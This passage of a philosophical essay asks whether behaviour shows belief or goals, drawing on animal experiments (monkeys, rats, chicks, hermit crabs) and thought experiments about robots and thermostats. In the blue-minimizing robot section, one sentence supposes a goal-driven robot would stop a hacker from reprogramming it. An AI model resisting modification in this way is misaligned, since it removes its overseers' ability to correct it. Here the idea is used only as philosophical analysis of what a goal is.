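If the monkeys' calls die away over fifty growl trials, the trigger may only be weakening, as it may have done in the Peckhams' wasp. That explanation is much poorer if the calls stop on the first trial after the monkeys examine the loudspeaker, while the other eleven clues work as before.

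If the monkeys called on hearing the bell, that would not prove they believed a leopard was near. The sound might remind them of the bell, and the bell of the leopard, so that a chain of associations produced the call without any belief. Even then, the call would not depend on a fixed list of stimuli. To distinguish such a chain from a belief, the observer would have to find out whether the monkeys can also use what they know to rule a leopard out, for instance by ignoring the bell after seeing her move it from the leopard to the goat.

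If the monkeys kept calling at the loudspeaker, that would not be conclusive either, because a false alarm does them little harm. Suppose that being surprised by a leopard is a hundred times as bad for the monkeys as making a needless call, and that a call prevents the surprise. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1%. If examining the loudspeaker lowers a monkey's estimate from 60% to 5%, it should still call, even though its belief has changed a great deal. The observer would do better to watch a response that sacrifices more, such as abandoning a tree full of ripe fruit. The wasp's repeated checks might be sensible for the same reason, since another look into the burrow takes little effort and an undetected parasite could kill the young she is providing for.

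### When a list of triggers imitates a belief

Explaining the call by a belief requires thirteen links, one from each of the twelve clues to the belief and one from the belief to the call. The list of triggers requires only twelve, so the belief is not the simpler explanation, even though it replaces twelve triggers with one state.

A belief requires fewer links than separate triggers when it guides several responses. Suppose the monkeys also climb higher, gather their infants and stay away from the water hole. With twelve clues and four responses, separate triggers require 12 × 4 = 48 links, while a belief requires 12 + 4 = 16. If a belief guides all four responses, a monkey that learns what the bell means should show all of them when they are useful, whereas with separate triggers it would have to learn each one separately.

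This is a reason to doubt Bennett's view that a variety of clues is enough. He could answer that he is counting general statements, not links, and that one statement about evidence covers every call. But a single statement can describe what many separate mechanisms do, so it does not show that anything in the monkey combines the clues.

Bennett raises this difficulty himself. He imagines discovering that an animal's brain contains thousands of different though related mechanisms, each linking one stimulus to one response, with no single part responsible for the whole pattern. He is sometimes strongly inclined to say that the animal would still have the belief. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he even treats a large number of mechanisms as a point in favour of belief. One mechanism rules out belief, thousands make it fully legitimate to speak of belief, and cases in between, presumably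 including twelve triggers, are "permissible but not very good".

His reason is that explaining behaviour by belief and desire reveals patterns that we would miss if we looked only at physiology. An observer who knows that a monkey has noticed a leopard may be able to predict that it will do something to escape, even without knowing whether it will climb, run or lie still. A physiologist with approximate knowledge of the monkey's brain might predict roughly how its limbs will move, but not whether it will grip the branch tightly enough to get away. This is a good reason to keep talking about beliefs, but whether it shows that the monkey has one depends on what a belief is. A dispositionalist can accept the thousands of mechanisms and still credit the monkey with a belief if its whole pattern of behaviour is right. A representationalist will want to know whether any state inside the monkey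 stands for the leopard, and Bennett admits that he sometimes writes as if there had to be such a state.

In practice, a list of triggers is easier to detect than this suggests. A designer who wanted a robot to imitate the monkeys could add the bell to its list, but only if she thought of it in advance. The observer can then try a whistle, a ribbon or a coloured light. Each new clue that the robot handles correctly makes it less plausible that it relies on a list, although no number of trials can rule out a longer one. It is harder to say whether behaviour would settle the matter if the list were complete.

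### Why prefer the simpler explanation?

Many researchers follow a rule, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, that one should never credit an animal with more thought than is needed to explain its behaviour. In 1990 Bennett endorsed the rule and said that without it the study of animal minds would be too undisciplined to be worth doing. A year later he wrote that he had been wrong about the rule's status and that it did not rest on any deep truth.

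If two explanations predict different behaviour, as they do for the bell, the observer should find out which prediction is correct. She can use the rule only to decide what to expect in the meantime. Bennett thinks the rule is generally good advice on Earth, where most mental life happens to be fairly simple. It would be bad advice on a planet where most creatures that seemed to pursue goals really were thinking about them. Even on Earth, it may be bad advice about young children, and Bennett agrees with the psychologist Andrew Whiten that the same may be true of chimpanzees.

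Sometimes two explanations predict the same behaviour. Bennett imagines an animal that can recognise one, two or three things and can tell when two groups are equal in number. Someone might suggest that it also has the concept of four, but that something prevents it from using the concept except when it compares groups. We should reject this suggestion because it adds a concept and an obstacle that don't help explain anything the animal does, not because it credits the animal with more intelligence. The more generous explanation would be better if the best theory of how the animal grasps one, two and three implied that it must grasp four as well, and if the animal had other obstacles of the same kind.

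Bennett's argument affects how we should treat robots. An observer may reasonably expect a vacuum cleaner to work by triggers, because she can find out how its makers built it. But she cannot assume the same of every machine, just as she could not assume that animals on another planet are simple because most animals on Earth are.

### People in ruts

People also repeat actions that do them no good. The draft essay *Human Sphexishness* (2003) suggests that phobias, compulsions and addictions may be extreme cases of sphexishness. The visitor's trembling on the glass walkway is a milder case, and by Bennett's test it is poor evidence that she believes she will fall.

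But the rest of her behaviour does respond to evidence. An observer who tested only her trembling and concluded that she had no beliefs would make the same mistake as the people who generalised about insects from a wasp's visits to its burrow. Observers therefore have to test each response separately, and a robot that retreats from the same rug every day might still respond to evidence in other ways.

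Feser thinks the difference between people and wasps is deeper than this. Injury, emotion and prejudice can get people stuck in a pattern of behaviour or thought, but he argues that healthy people can in principle notice the pattern and break it because they have concepts, which the wasp lacks. He says we know directly that we have concepts and don't infer it from our flexible behaviour. Even if he is right about people, we can't know directly whether a wasp or a robot has concepts, so we still need to test its behaviour.

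According to Feser, Dennett holds that every purely physical system is ultimately sphexish, because it can respond only to the physical form of a signal and never to its meaning. A sufficiently complex system only comes close to responding to meaning. Feser objects that no amount of complexity could bring it any closer. But if Dennett is right, an ingenious experimenter could eventually find circumstances in which any of us would respond inappropriately, so a single failure would not show that a creature has no beliefs. It would matter more how many of its responses fail, and how far the experimenter has to depart from ordinary circumstances to make them fail.

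## Rats, chicks and hermit crabs: testing whether an animal acts for a goal

A rat that presses a lever and eats the pellet that drops out seems to press in order to get food, but the sight of the lever might trigger the movement only because food has often followed it in the past. Bennett's tests mainly concern what an animal believes, because they vary the evidence it has. To find out whether the rat presses to get food, an experimenter also has to change what the rat wants.

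The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defended a way of testing whether an animal acts for a goal in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), having proposed it five years earlier. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action depends on both, combined rationally.

### What acting for a goal requires

Suppose the rat presses the lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food. If it lacked either the desire or the belief, it would have no reason to press. So it should press less once it has had a chance to learn that pressing no longer brings food, and also once it no longer wants the food. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends both on what the agent expects it to bring about and on how much the agent currently values that outcome.

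Experimenters test the first prediction by changing how the reward depends on the action. The better method is to keep the rewards coming but make them independent of the lever. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others. If the experimenter adds free pellets in 5% of the other seconds, the rat's chance of a pellet is 5% per second whether or not it presses. Disconnecting the lever would prove little, because a learned reaction also fades when rewards stop.

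In 1980 L. J. Hammond gave thirsty rats free water in much this way, and they pressed less. But they might just have been less thirsty, or too busy drinking to press. So in 1989 Dickinson and C. W. Mulatero used two actions that earned different rewards. Free deliveries of one reward reduced the action that earned it more than they reduced the other, which is hard to explain by distraction.

### Rats that had gone off their food

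Testing the second prediction requires outcome devaluation, which means making a reward unwanted after training. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then put one group off the food it had worked for, and a control group off the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Adams and Dickinson did this by pairing the food several times with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

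Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those that had developed an aversion to the food they used to earn pressed less than the control group. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

The last step had to be run without food. If pellets had still dropped out, each press would have brought the rat something disgusting, which could have weakened its reaction to the lever even if it had no idea what pressing was for. Without pellets, the rat never experienced a press followed by disgusting food. It had learned that pressing brought pellets and later, without pressing anything, that the pellets were bad. To press less from the start, it had to put the two together.

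A reflex theorist would expect the rats to keep pressing the lever. In the traditional account of learning by reward, food strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, but the food is not part of that link. Making the food disgusting should therefore not affect a rat's pressing until it presses the lever and gets some.

Rats do not always act on such a change straight away. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in a single session to press for sugar solution, and then made them ill once. The rats kept pressing the next time unless they had tasted the solution again in between, as if they had to discover that they no longer liked it. Adams and Dickinson's rats had the chance to discover this because they went through several rounds of eating and illness.

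Heyes and Dickinson describe a similar problem for experimenters. Rats press a lever for sugar solution more or less when thirsty than when hungry, but only if they have previously had both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who did not know this could wrongly conclude that the rats' pressing had nothing to do with what they wanted.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Immediately afterwards, half had an injection that made them ill. The others had the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the solution. The next day, with no reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the solution again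 after the illness reduced the first action and had no effect on the second.

The researchers conclude that the response nearest the food is partly Pavlovian, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs, while the earlier response depends on the reward's value as the rat has experienced it. Robert Rescorla had reported that devaluation could reduce lever pressing and chain pulling even when rats had not tasted the reward again. But his rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the response nearest the food. A drop after devaluation is therefore weaker evidence of belief and desire when the response comes just before the food. Experimenters also need to show that the response depends on what it brings about.

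### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that practice can remove the effect of devaluation. Rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing the lever pressed less once they no longer liked the food, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. The longer training had apparently turned lever pressing into a habit, a learned response to a stimulus that no longer depends on the current value of its outcome.

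During training, an observer would have seen both groups of rats pressing a lever for food. The well-trained rats' habit does not show that they had no relevant beliefs or desires. They might have known that the lever brought a food they no longer wanted and pressed it anyway, like someone who presses a light switch during a power cut.

How the experimenter arranges the rewards also affects how easily habits form. If a rat gets one pellet for every 20 presses, it can double its food by pressing twice as fast. If it gets a pellet for the first press after each minute, pressing 40 times a minute earns hardly more than pressing 20 times. Habits tend to form more easily under the second arrangement, perhaps because the rat has less experience of extra effort bringing extra food. The type of action may matter too. In one comparison, rats had long practice at both pressing a lever and pulling a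 chain. After eating their fill of the food an action earned, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain less.

Long training does not reliably produce habits, even in rats. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite Adams for the claim that it does, and a 2002 experiment by Ruth Colwill and S. M. Triola as evidence against that claim.

The evidence from people is weaker still. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons for sweets and savoury snacks, then let them eat one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that food, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, in which longer training did not make people's responses more habitual.

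People do form habits, but a few hours in a laboratory may not be enough, especially when participants are paying attention to the task. De Wit's group also noted that, in research on compulsive behaviour, the devaluation test alone cannot show whether someone keeps working for a reward she does not want because of a strong habit or a weak ability to act on her goals.

### Chicks and a food cup that runs away

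In their 1990 paper, Heyes and Dickinson used an experiment with chicks to argue that a hungry chick hurrying towards a food dish may not be acting for a goal. This behaviour looks like an especially clear case of acting for a goal because every chick has to walk to its food, whereas no wild rat has to press a lever.

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 very young chicks in a straight alley containing a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick walked, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. If the cup was 10 cm away and the chick walked 5 cm towards it, the cup retreated 10 cm and the gap grew to 15 cm. If the chick instead walked 5 cm away, the cup followed it for 10 cm and the gap shrank to 5 cm. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only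 half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking towards it for twice the usual distance.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute for each. The chicks that had to walk away reached the food on 35% of trials if only the cup moved, and on 22% if all their visible surroundings moved with it. The other chicks reached it on 99% and 94% of trials. Many of the unsuccessful chicks ran after the cup and drove it down the alley, some so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the motor off, they reached the food on at least 97% of trials, so they had not failed because they were too weak or too frightened.

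Heyes and Dickinson take this to show that the chicks' running does not depend on a belief about what running achieves. A chick that approached the cup because it believed this would bring food should have changed direction after plenty of evidence that walking away worked better. If the sight of food simply triggered approach, a chick would keep running after the cup, as most of these chicks did.

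But several chicks did better than this suggests. When only the cup moved, a piece of glittering tape marked the place where chick and cup would meet. Nine of the ten chicks tested this way learned to head for the tape, and at some point they reached the food four times in a row from the farthest starting position. Then they began turning towards the cup too early and chased it away again. In the group whose surroundings also moved, one chick succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways with its neck stretched up, apparently watching some tape above the cup to see when to stop. If it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup like the others.

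Hershberger still thought the chicks had a goal. In his view, a chick chooses what to approach, and its legs then automatically do whatever normally makes that thing look larger. If the cup moves the wrong way, each attempt to correct the error increases it. Similarly, a driver reversing a trailer for the first time may steer the wrong way even though she wants to park and her instructor has just told her which way to turn the wheel.

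The experiment therefore suggests that looking at food starts an approach that the chick cannot easily redirect, even when approaching keeps the food away. The chick that stepped sideways may have avoided this by not looking at the food. The experiment does not show that chicks have no beliefs or desires.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought Heyes and Dickinson were too quick to rule out belief. Since Hershberger's chicks still got food on about 30% of trials, they might have kept believing that approaching the cup was the way to get it. An imperfect method can seem worth continuing if the agent has not noticed a better one.

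Heyes and Dickinson reply with the example of a pigeon that had started to peck at a small visual signal that regularly came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away because the signal no longer led to food. Once the pigeon stopped, food followed the signal again, and it resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and such cycles often continue indefinitely.

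Allen and Bekoff's explanation does not work for this pigeon. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, the food it got by not pecking made it peck again, as one would expect if the signal triggered pecking whenever the signal predicted food.

The reply is less decisive about the chicks. Some of them also improved and then got worse, but Hershberger attributes this to a conflict between heading for the tape and heading for the cup, not to a cycle like the pigeon's. Allen and Bekoff could still say the chicks held a mistaken belief, but they would have to explain why chicks that had repeatedly reached the food by walking away from it did not correct the mistake.

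Allen and Bekoff also object that no experiment can refute a single belief attribution, because an observer can always save it by changing her other assumptions. If a rat still presses after devaluation, she can say it believes that the food has improved. Heyes and Dickinson agree that no single result is final, and their own example of the thirsty rats shows how a test can lead to the wrong conclusion. But they think there must be some conditions under which observers would give up an explanation by belief. Otherwise observers could also use belief to explain why a sunflower turns towards the sun. Dennett and the zoologist Donald Griffin both encouraged researchers to describe animals in mental terms, and Heyes (1987) had already complained, in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, that neither gave adequate guidance on when not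 to.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, is wary of settling the conditions for belief in advance. He compares the study of belief to the early study of gold, when chemists knew some of gold's properties but not its atomic structure. If they had defined gold by colour and hardness, they might have ruled out other forms of it before discovering them. Researchers can likewise start with several rough marks of belief and see which prove useful.

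One mark Allen suggests is the ability to treat one's own perceptions as misleading. He cites observations of male vervet monkeys, which behaved less aggressively towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through glass. When she was behind a one-way mirror, they could not see her, but she could see them, and she was aggressive towards them afterwards. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than dealing with the infant. They may have learned that they could be watched even when they saw no one watching. The evidence is anecdotal, and the males may simply have come to associate the mirror with an attack. But the observations suggest a way to test for this ability, which neither devaluation nor a receding cup provides.

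A further objection, from Allen and Bekoff, is that an animal that fails the test might still have a mental state that represents something and causes behaviour without practical reasoning. If Gendler is right about the glass walkway, the visitor's trembling is an example, because it comes from a representation of a cliff but does not serve any plan of hers. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such cases may exist, but they doubt that we can easily recognise one in an animal. A bee may find its way home as if it had a map, but evolution can produce behaviour that is sensible in ordinary conditions without the bee representing anything. They therefore want experimenters to create unusual conditions, in which the sensible response differs from the built-in one.

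This is a good reason not to conclude that the bee has a map until such an experiment supports it, but it is not evidence that the bee lacks one. An animal that fails the goal-directed test may still represent the world, and may even have beliefs that don't affect the action the experimenter chose.

### Hermit crabs that put up with a shock

Allen and Bekoff also said that Heyes and Dickinson's methods took too little account of how animals live. Experiments on hermit crabs use a choice that matters to them in nature. A hermit crab protects its soft abdomen by living in an empty sea-snail shell, and it prefers some kinds of shell to others. If something hurts it inside the shell, it can leave, but then it has no protection.

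In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave some hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when the shell came from a snail species they preferred. Most of the crabs stayed. When the experimenters later offered these crabs a new shell, the shocked ones were more likely than the others to approach it and move in. They also approached it faster and spent less time investigating it before moving in.

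In 2016 Barry Magee and Elwood varied the danger outside the shell. Each shock had a higher voltage than the last, and some crabs could smell a predator in the water. These crabs were less likely to leave their shells than crabs in water with no added smell. Among the crabs that did leave, the smell did not affect the voltage at which they came out.

The crabs seem to have traded off getting away from the shock against keeping a good shell and avoiding a predator. If the shock had triggered leaving as a tap below the knee triggers a kick, the quality of the shell and a smell in the water should have made little difference. The crabs' later interest in new shells suggests a change that outlasts the shock, which fits the idea that fear and pain are lasting states rather than momentary reactions.

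But a slightly more complicated mechanism could produce the same trade-off. Suppose a shock pushes the crab out with a strength of 5, while a poor shell holds it in with a strength of 3 and a good one with a strength of 6. The crab leaves the poor shell but stays in the good one. If the smell of a predator adds 3 to the hold, the crab stays in the poor shell too, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. This mechanism has to compare several signals, but it does not need to represent what will happen if the crab leaves. Even the knee jerk varies with attention, so a response that varies with other conditions may still be partly reflexive.

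The crabs may have been responding to strong smells in general rather than to danger. Magee and Elwood found that a strong smell from a harmless animal also kept crabs in their shells, although a weak one did not. To find out whether a crab leaves its shell to escape the shock, experimenters would have to change what leaving achieves, for example by letting some crabs learn that the shocks continue outside.

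The trade-off is even weaker evidence of feeling. Elwood and Magee describe their result as consistent with pain but not proof of it. A person weighing a painful job against good pay feels the pain, but a machine could compare 5 with 6 without feeling anything. Anyone who takes the crabs' choices as evidence of pain has to give a further reason to think that crabs feel something when they make this kind of comparison.

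### Could associations alone pass the test?

In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001), Butterfill argues that associations cannot easily explain how rats behave in devaluation experiments. The crucial evidence is that a rat made ill after drinking sugar solution at first presses the lever as eagerly as before, and stops only after it encounters the solution again. If the rat associates the lever with the solution, and has had an aversion to the solution since its illness, the association should immediately discourage it from pressing. Butterfill's explanation is that the rat wants the solution until it discovers its aversion, so its pressing serves a purpose.

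Butterfill admits that somebody might find an associative explanation, and Balleine and colleagues describe one. On their account, the illness creates a link between the solution and whatever makes the rat feel sick. The link makes the rat feel disgust only when it tastes the solution again, and only then does the rat value the solution less. That would explain why the rat presses eagerly before this second taste.

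de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue more generally that associations can do the work of belief and desire. In their model, the thought of a goal can call to mind an action that achieved it before. The thought of an action can also call to mind its outcome, whose present value then makes the animal more or less ready to act. They think the second route is especially important for choosing what to do in the light of current needs.

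A simple formula shows how such a mechanism could pass the devaluation test:

readiness to press = habit + (association between pressing and food × value of the food)

Suppose after brief training the habit has a strength of 0.1, the association has a strength of 0.8, and the food has a value of 1. The rat's readiness to press is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. If the food loses all its value, readiness falls to 0.1, even though the rat has never received bad food for pressing the lever. Long training might raise the habit to 0.8 and reduce the influence of the association to 0.1. Readiness would still start at 0.9, but devaluation would lower it only to 0.8. The mechanism can also pass the contingency test if the association weakens when food comes just as often without pressing.

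So a purely associative mechanism can pass. What this implies depends partly on whether such an association could itself be a belief. Thinking of salt may make someone think of pepper even if they don't believe that salt produces pepper. Similarly, a rat might think of food whenever it thinks of pressing without believing that pressing brings food. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) point out that researchers who treat sensitivity to devaluation as evidence of causal knowledge are assuming that the two are connected.

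In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tried to test rats' causal knowledge more directly. The rats learned that a light came before a tone and also before food. When the tone sounded by itself, the rats looked for food, as if they inferred that the light had been on. But when they produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever, they looked for food less. A rat that knew its own press had caused the tone would have no reason to think the light had been on. Critics replied that a rat busy at the lever may have less opportunity to look for food.

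Some philosophers would credit the rat with acting for reasons even if it could use its knowledge of the lever in only one setting. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have reasons tied to a particular context without full conceptual abilities, as long as they can make mistakes and their reasons form part of a wider pattern. Butterfill thinks an action can serve a purpose even if the agent doesn't know why it makes sense. For example, people often run for a bus without considering whether they hope to reach it in time or to get the driver to wait.

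On views like these, the rat that stops pressing the lever once the food disgusts it is acting for a goal, unlike the pigeon pecking at its signal. That isn't enough for belief as defined here, which must also combine with other beliefs and guide more than one kind of action. An experimenter could test for this by moving the lever, blocking the usual route to the food, or offering a new way to get it, and seeing whether the rat uses what it has learned. An engineer could program a robot with the formula above in a few lines of code, so anyone who credits a rat with beliefs merely for passing the devaluation test would have to credit that robot with them too.

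## A robot that shoots at blue: whether hard-wired behaviour shows a goal

A robot with only fixed triggers could still appear to pursue a goal. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser mounted on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the colours in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the scene that looks blue, and then moves on.

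Anyone watching the robot would probably conclude that its purpose was to destroy blue things. It might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a government weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms. In either case, they would be tempted to call it a blue-minimiser, a machine that exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

### The hologram and the lens

Alexander first puts the robot in a room with a grey projector, which casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, which the beam cannot damage. It does the same each time it enters the room. A machine trying to get rid of blue would do better to destroy the projector.

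Next, someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, although the lens will ruin its supposed mission, and it does not correct for the lens afterwards. It shoots at yellow things and leaves blue ones alone.

An observer could still claim that the robot has a goal by adding exceptions, for example that it wants to minimise whatever its present camera registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means bending a curve through every past data point, which makes it predict new ones badly. The robot's short program is already enough to predict everything it does. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its builders may have had a goal, but they gave the robot only a rule for shooting.

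A guard who had never heard of holograms might also fire at one, so a single shot shows very little. The repeated shots are better evidence, because the guard would soon notice they had no effect. The lens might fool her too, but only until she looked at her own hands.

### An intelligent module that cannot steer

Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the robot's code and learns about itself only by watching what the robot does, so it concludes, as other observers do, that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Teaching the module how hologram projectors work does not change where the laser points. After someone fits the lens, the module realises that it is shooting yellow things, and it may be horrified that it can no longer find the will to destroy blue ones.

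Alexander has the robot consult several advisers. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, explains that it contains two agents, one opposed to blue and the other to yellow, who could agree to take turns. Alexander thinks such explanations have some merit, but that the main mistake was everyone's earlier assumption that the robot was minimising blue.

A woman with acrophobia is in a similar position when she says that the balcony is safe but hurries indoors anyway. Knowing that it is safe ought to change her response, but it doesn't. She may also misread herself by taking her fear as a sign of danger, much as the module takes its shots as a sign of a mission. Hanson's two agents resemble the two contradictory beliefs that Albahari suggests a phobic visitor holds.

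But the woman's knowledge affects most of what she does. She lets her friends stay out on the balcony, and she may book a course of treatment, which can reduce the fear itself. The module's knowledge affects nothing the robot does. One commenter asked whether the robot had two programs that did not interact, one for shooting and one for thinking. That seems to fit Alexander's description. The module is like a passenger who thinks she is driving. It can have real beliefs, and perhaps even a real desire to rid the world of blue, without causing any of the shots. So even if a machine does have beliefs and desires, we cannot assume that they explain a particular response.

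### Is a goal whatever a control system keeps constant?

Richard, a commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, objected that saying the robot has no goal because it runs a program is like saying it has no goal because it is made of atoms. He thought engineers could already explain what a goal is. A control system measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. For the robot, he took the quantity to be the number of blue objects and the target to be zero. If the robot meets a blue object that its laser cannot destroy, it is failing, but it is still a control system.

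His main example was the thermostat. On a workbench it looks like a simple trigger, since warming the sensor opens a switch and cooling it closes the switch. In a house, the same device keeps the room at a steady temperature when the weather changes or someone leaves a door open. If you put a candle next to the thermostat, the rest of the room gets colder, which would baffle anyone who did not know the thermostat was there. The thermostat keeps the temperature constant at its own sensor, and the rest of the room usually stays steady too.

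The candle can be used to find which quantity a control system keeps constant, and the lens can be used to test the robot in the same way. With the lens on, the robot no longer reduces the number of blue objects, but it still reduces what its camera registers as blue. If it has a goal in Richard's sense, the goal seems to concern the camera's readings, as another commenter suggested. Alexander answered that a robot with that goal would fire once, at its own camera, and then stay still. The commenter replied that a system need not pursue its goal efficiently.

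Alexander had a more demanding idea of a goal. He argued that a robot with the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because more terrorists would survive if the hacker succeeded. The robot in his example would not stop the hacker. When the module's understanding of the projector did not change where the robot shot, he began to suspect that the shooting was a reflex.

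Alexander accepted that a thermostat is a control system but still thought of his robot as a stimulus-response device. The distinction has some basis, because a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm enough, whereas the robot fires and moves on whether or not the blue has gone.

Neither machine has a desire as defined here. If the boiler breaks, a thermostat does not look for another source of heat. But Richard's example shows that a fixed mechanism can keep something constant despite disturbances its designer never listed. So an observer who interferes with a machine and sees it repeatedly restore the same state needs more evidence before saying that it wants that state.

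### A robot that predicts

Other commenters pointed out that Alexander's robot does not choose its actions for their consequences. In reply, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a robot that does but behaves the same way. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured squares, always predicts that shooting a blue square will change its colour, and prefers outcomes with fewer blue squares. If it detects three blue squares, it predicts two if it fires and three if it does not, so it fires.

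In the hologram room, this robot fires, still detects three blue squares, and makes the same prediction again. Nobody watching could tell it from Alexander's robot. Whether their internal difference matters depends partly on whether belief consists of inner states or, as superficialists hold, of behaviour and perhaps experience.

Wei Dai used the example to ask what such a robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured squares. One commenter thought it wants to do whatever leaves the fewest blue squares according to its own model, which may not amount to a coherent wish about the real world. Another replied that the question matters to people and not to the robot. A person who discovered that her picture of the world was badly wrong could reconsider what she wanted, or trust the judgement of a wiser version of herself, but the robot can do neither.

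The grid robot has part of what a desire requires, because its preference for less blue is separate from its predictions and could be combined with other predictions. But its prediction that shooting works is not a belief as defined here, because no evidence can change it.

Suppose we let the robot learn, starting as if it had seen nine successes in ten shots and adding each new shot to the record. After ten failures in the hologram room, its estimate of the chance of success is 9 in 20, or 45%. If removing a blue square is worth the energy of five shots, the robot stops once its estimate falls below 20%, which happens after 36 failures. It would then behave differently from Alexander's robot. To shoot the projector instead, it would also have to represent what projectors do.

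### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) ascribes beliefs and a goal to a thermostat that switches the heating off when a room is a degree too warm and on when it is a degree too cold. The three possible beliefs are that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal is that the room should be OK. McCarthy does not ascribe to it any beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on, and he does not require it to understand the concept of "too cold".

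McCarthy thinks it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Doing so is useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. He admits that the benefit is modest for a thermostat, an example he chose partly as a provocation. But the same description fits thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

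It also gave him a way to think about a fault at home. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. Neither did; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replies to McCarthy that the study of the mind takes it as a starting fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. For Searle, a real belief has content that can fit the world or fail to, and it can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He thinks we describe tools in mental terms because they extend our own purposes. He adds that if McCarthy were right, AI research could not tell us what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

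McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he ascribed beliefs only to systems that are best described that way. He excluded telephones and light switches but held that thermostats sometimes qualify. His example is telling a child that holding a candle under a thermostat can fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He also argued that a theory of belief needs simple cases, just as the number system includes 0 and 1 even though nobody needs numbers to deal with empty or one-member sets.

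Searle says that he asserts his main point without arguing for it, and some of his requirements seem too strict. People believe that they have heads, though few are anxious or superstitious about it. The candle also suggests that a thermostat can meet the requirement that a belief can be false. The thermostat's state has the function of tracking the room's temperature, and the candle makes that state wrong.

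McCarthy's examples have a different weakness. They show that talking about beliefs is convenient, but a plumber could find the fault just as easily by checking whether a sensor was reading low. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett is sometimes willing to treat even a thermostat as a rational agent with beliefs. We can predict everything a thermostat will do from its design.

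Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also notes that little connects a thermostat's states with temperature in particular. If someone attached the same mechanism to different devices, it could regulate the water in a tank. He thinks that more sensors and more ways of acting narrow down what a system's states could be about, and that there is no sharp point at which real belief begins. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would say that an animal wants food only if it seeks food in many different ways that no single mechanism would explain.

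The thermostat therefore represents the temperature in a minimal sense but does not have a belief about it. A person standing by the candle could see frost on the window and work out that the flame was misleading her. The thermostat has nothing to compare its reading with, and the reading only works a switch. A better controller that McCarthy describes would come closer to having beliefs, because it would detect whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them.

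### Tortoises, vehicles and artificial insects

Roboticists have also built machines to find out how much behaviour simple connections can produce. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, start with a machine that has no sensors, motors or electronics. It walks down a slope on two legs because of the shape and weight of its parts.

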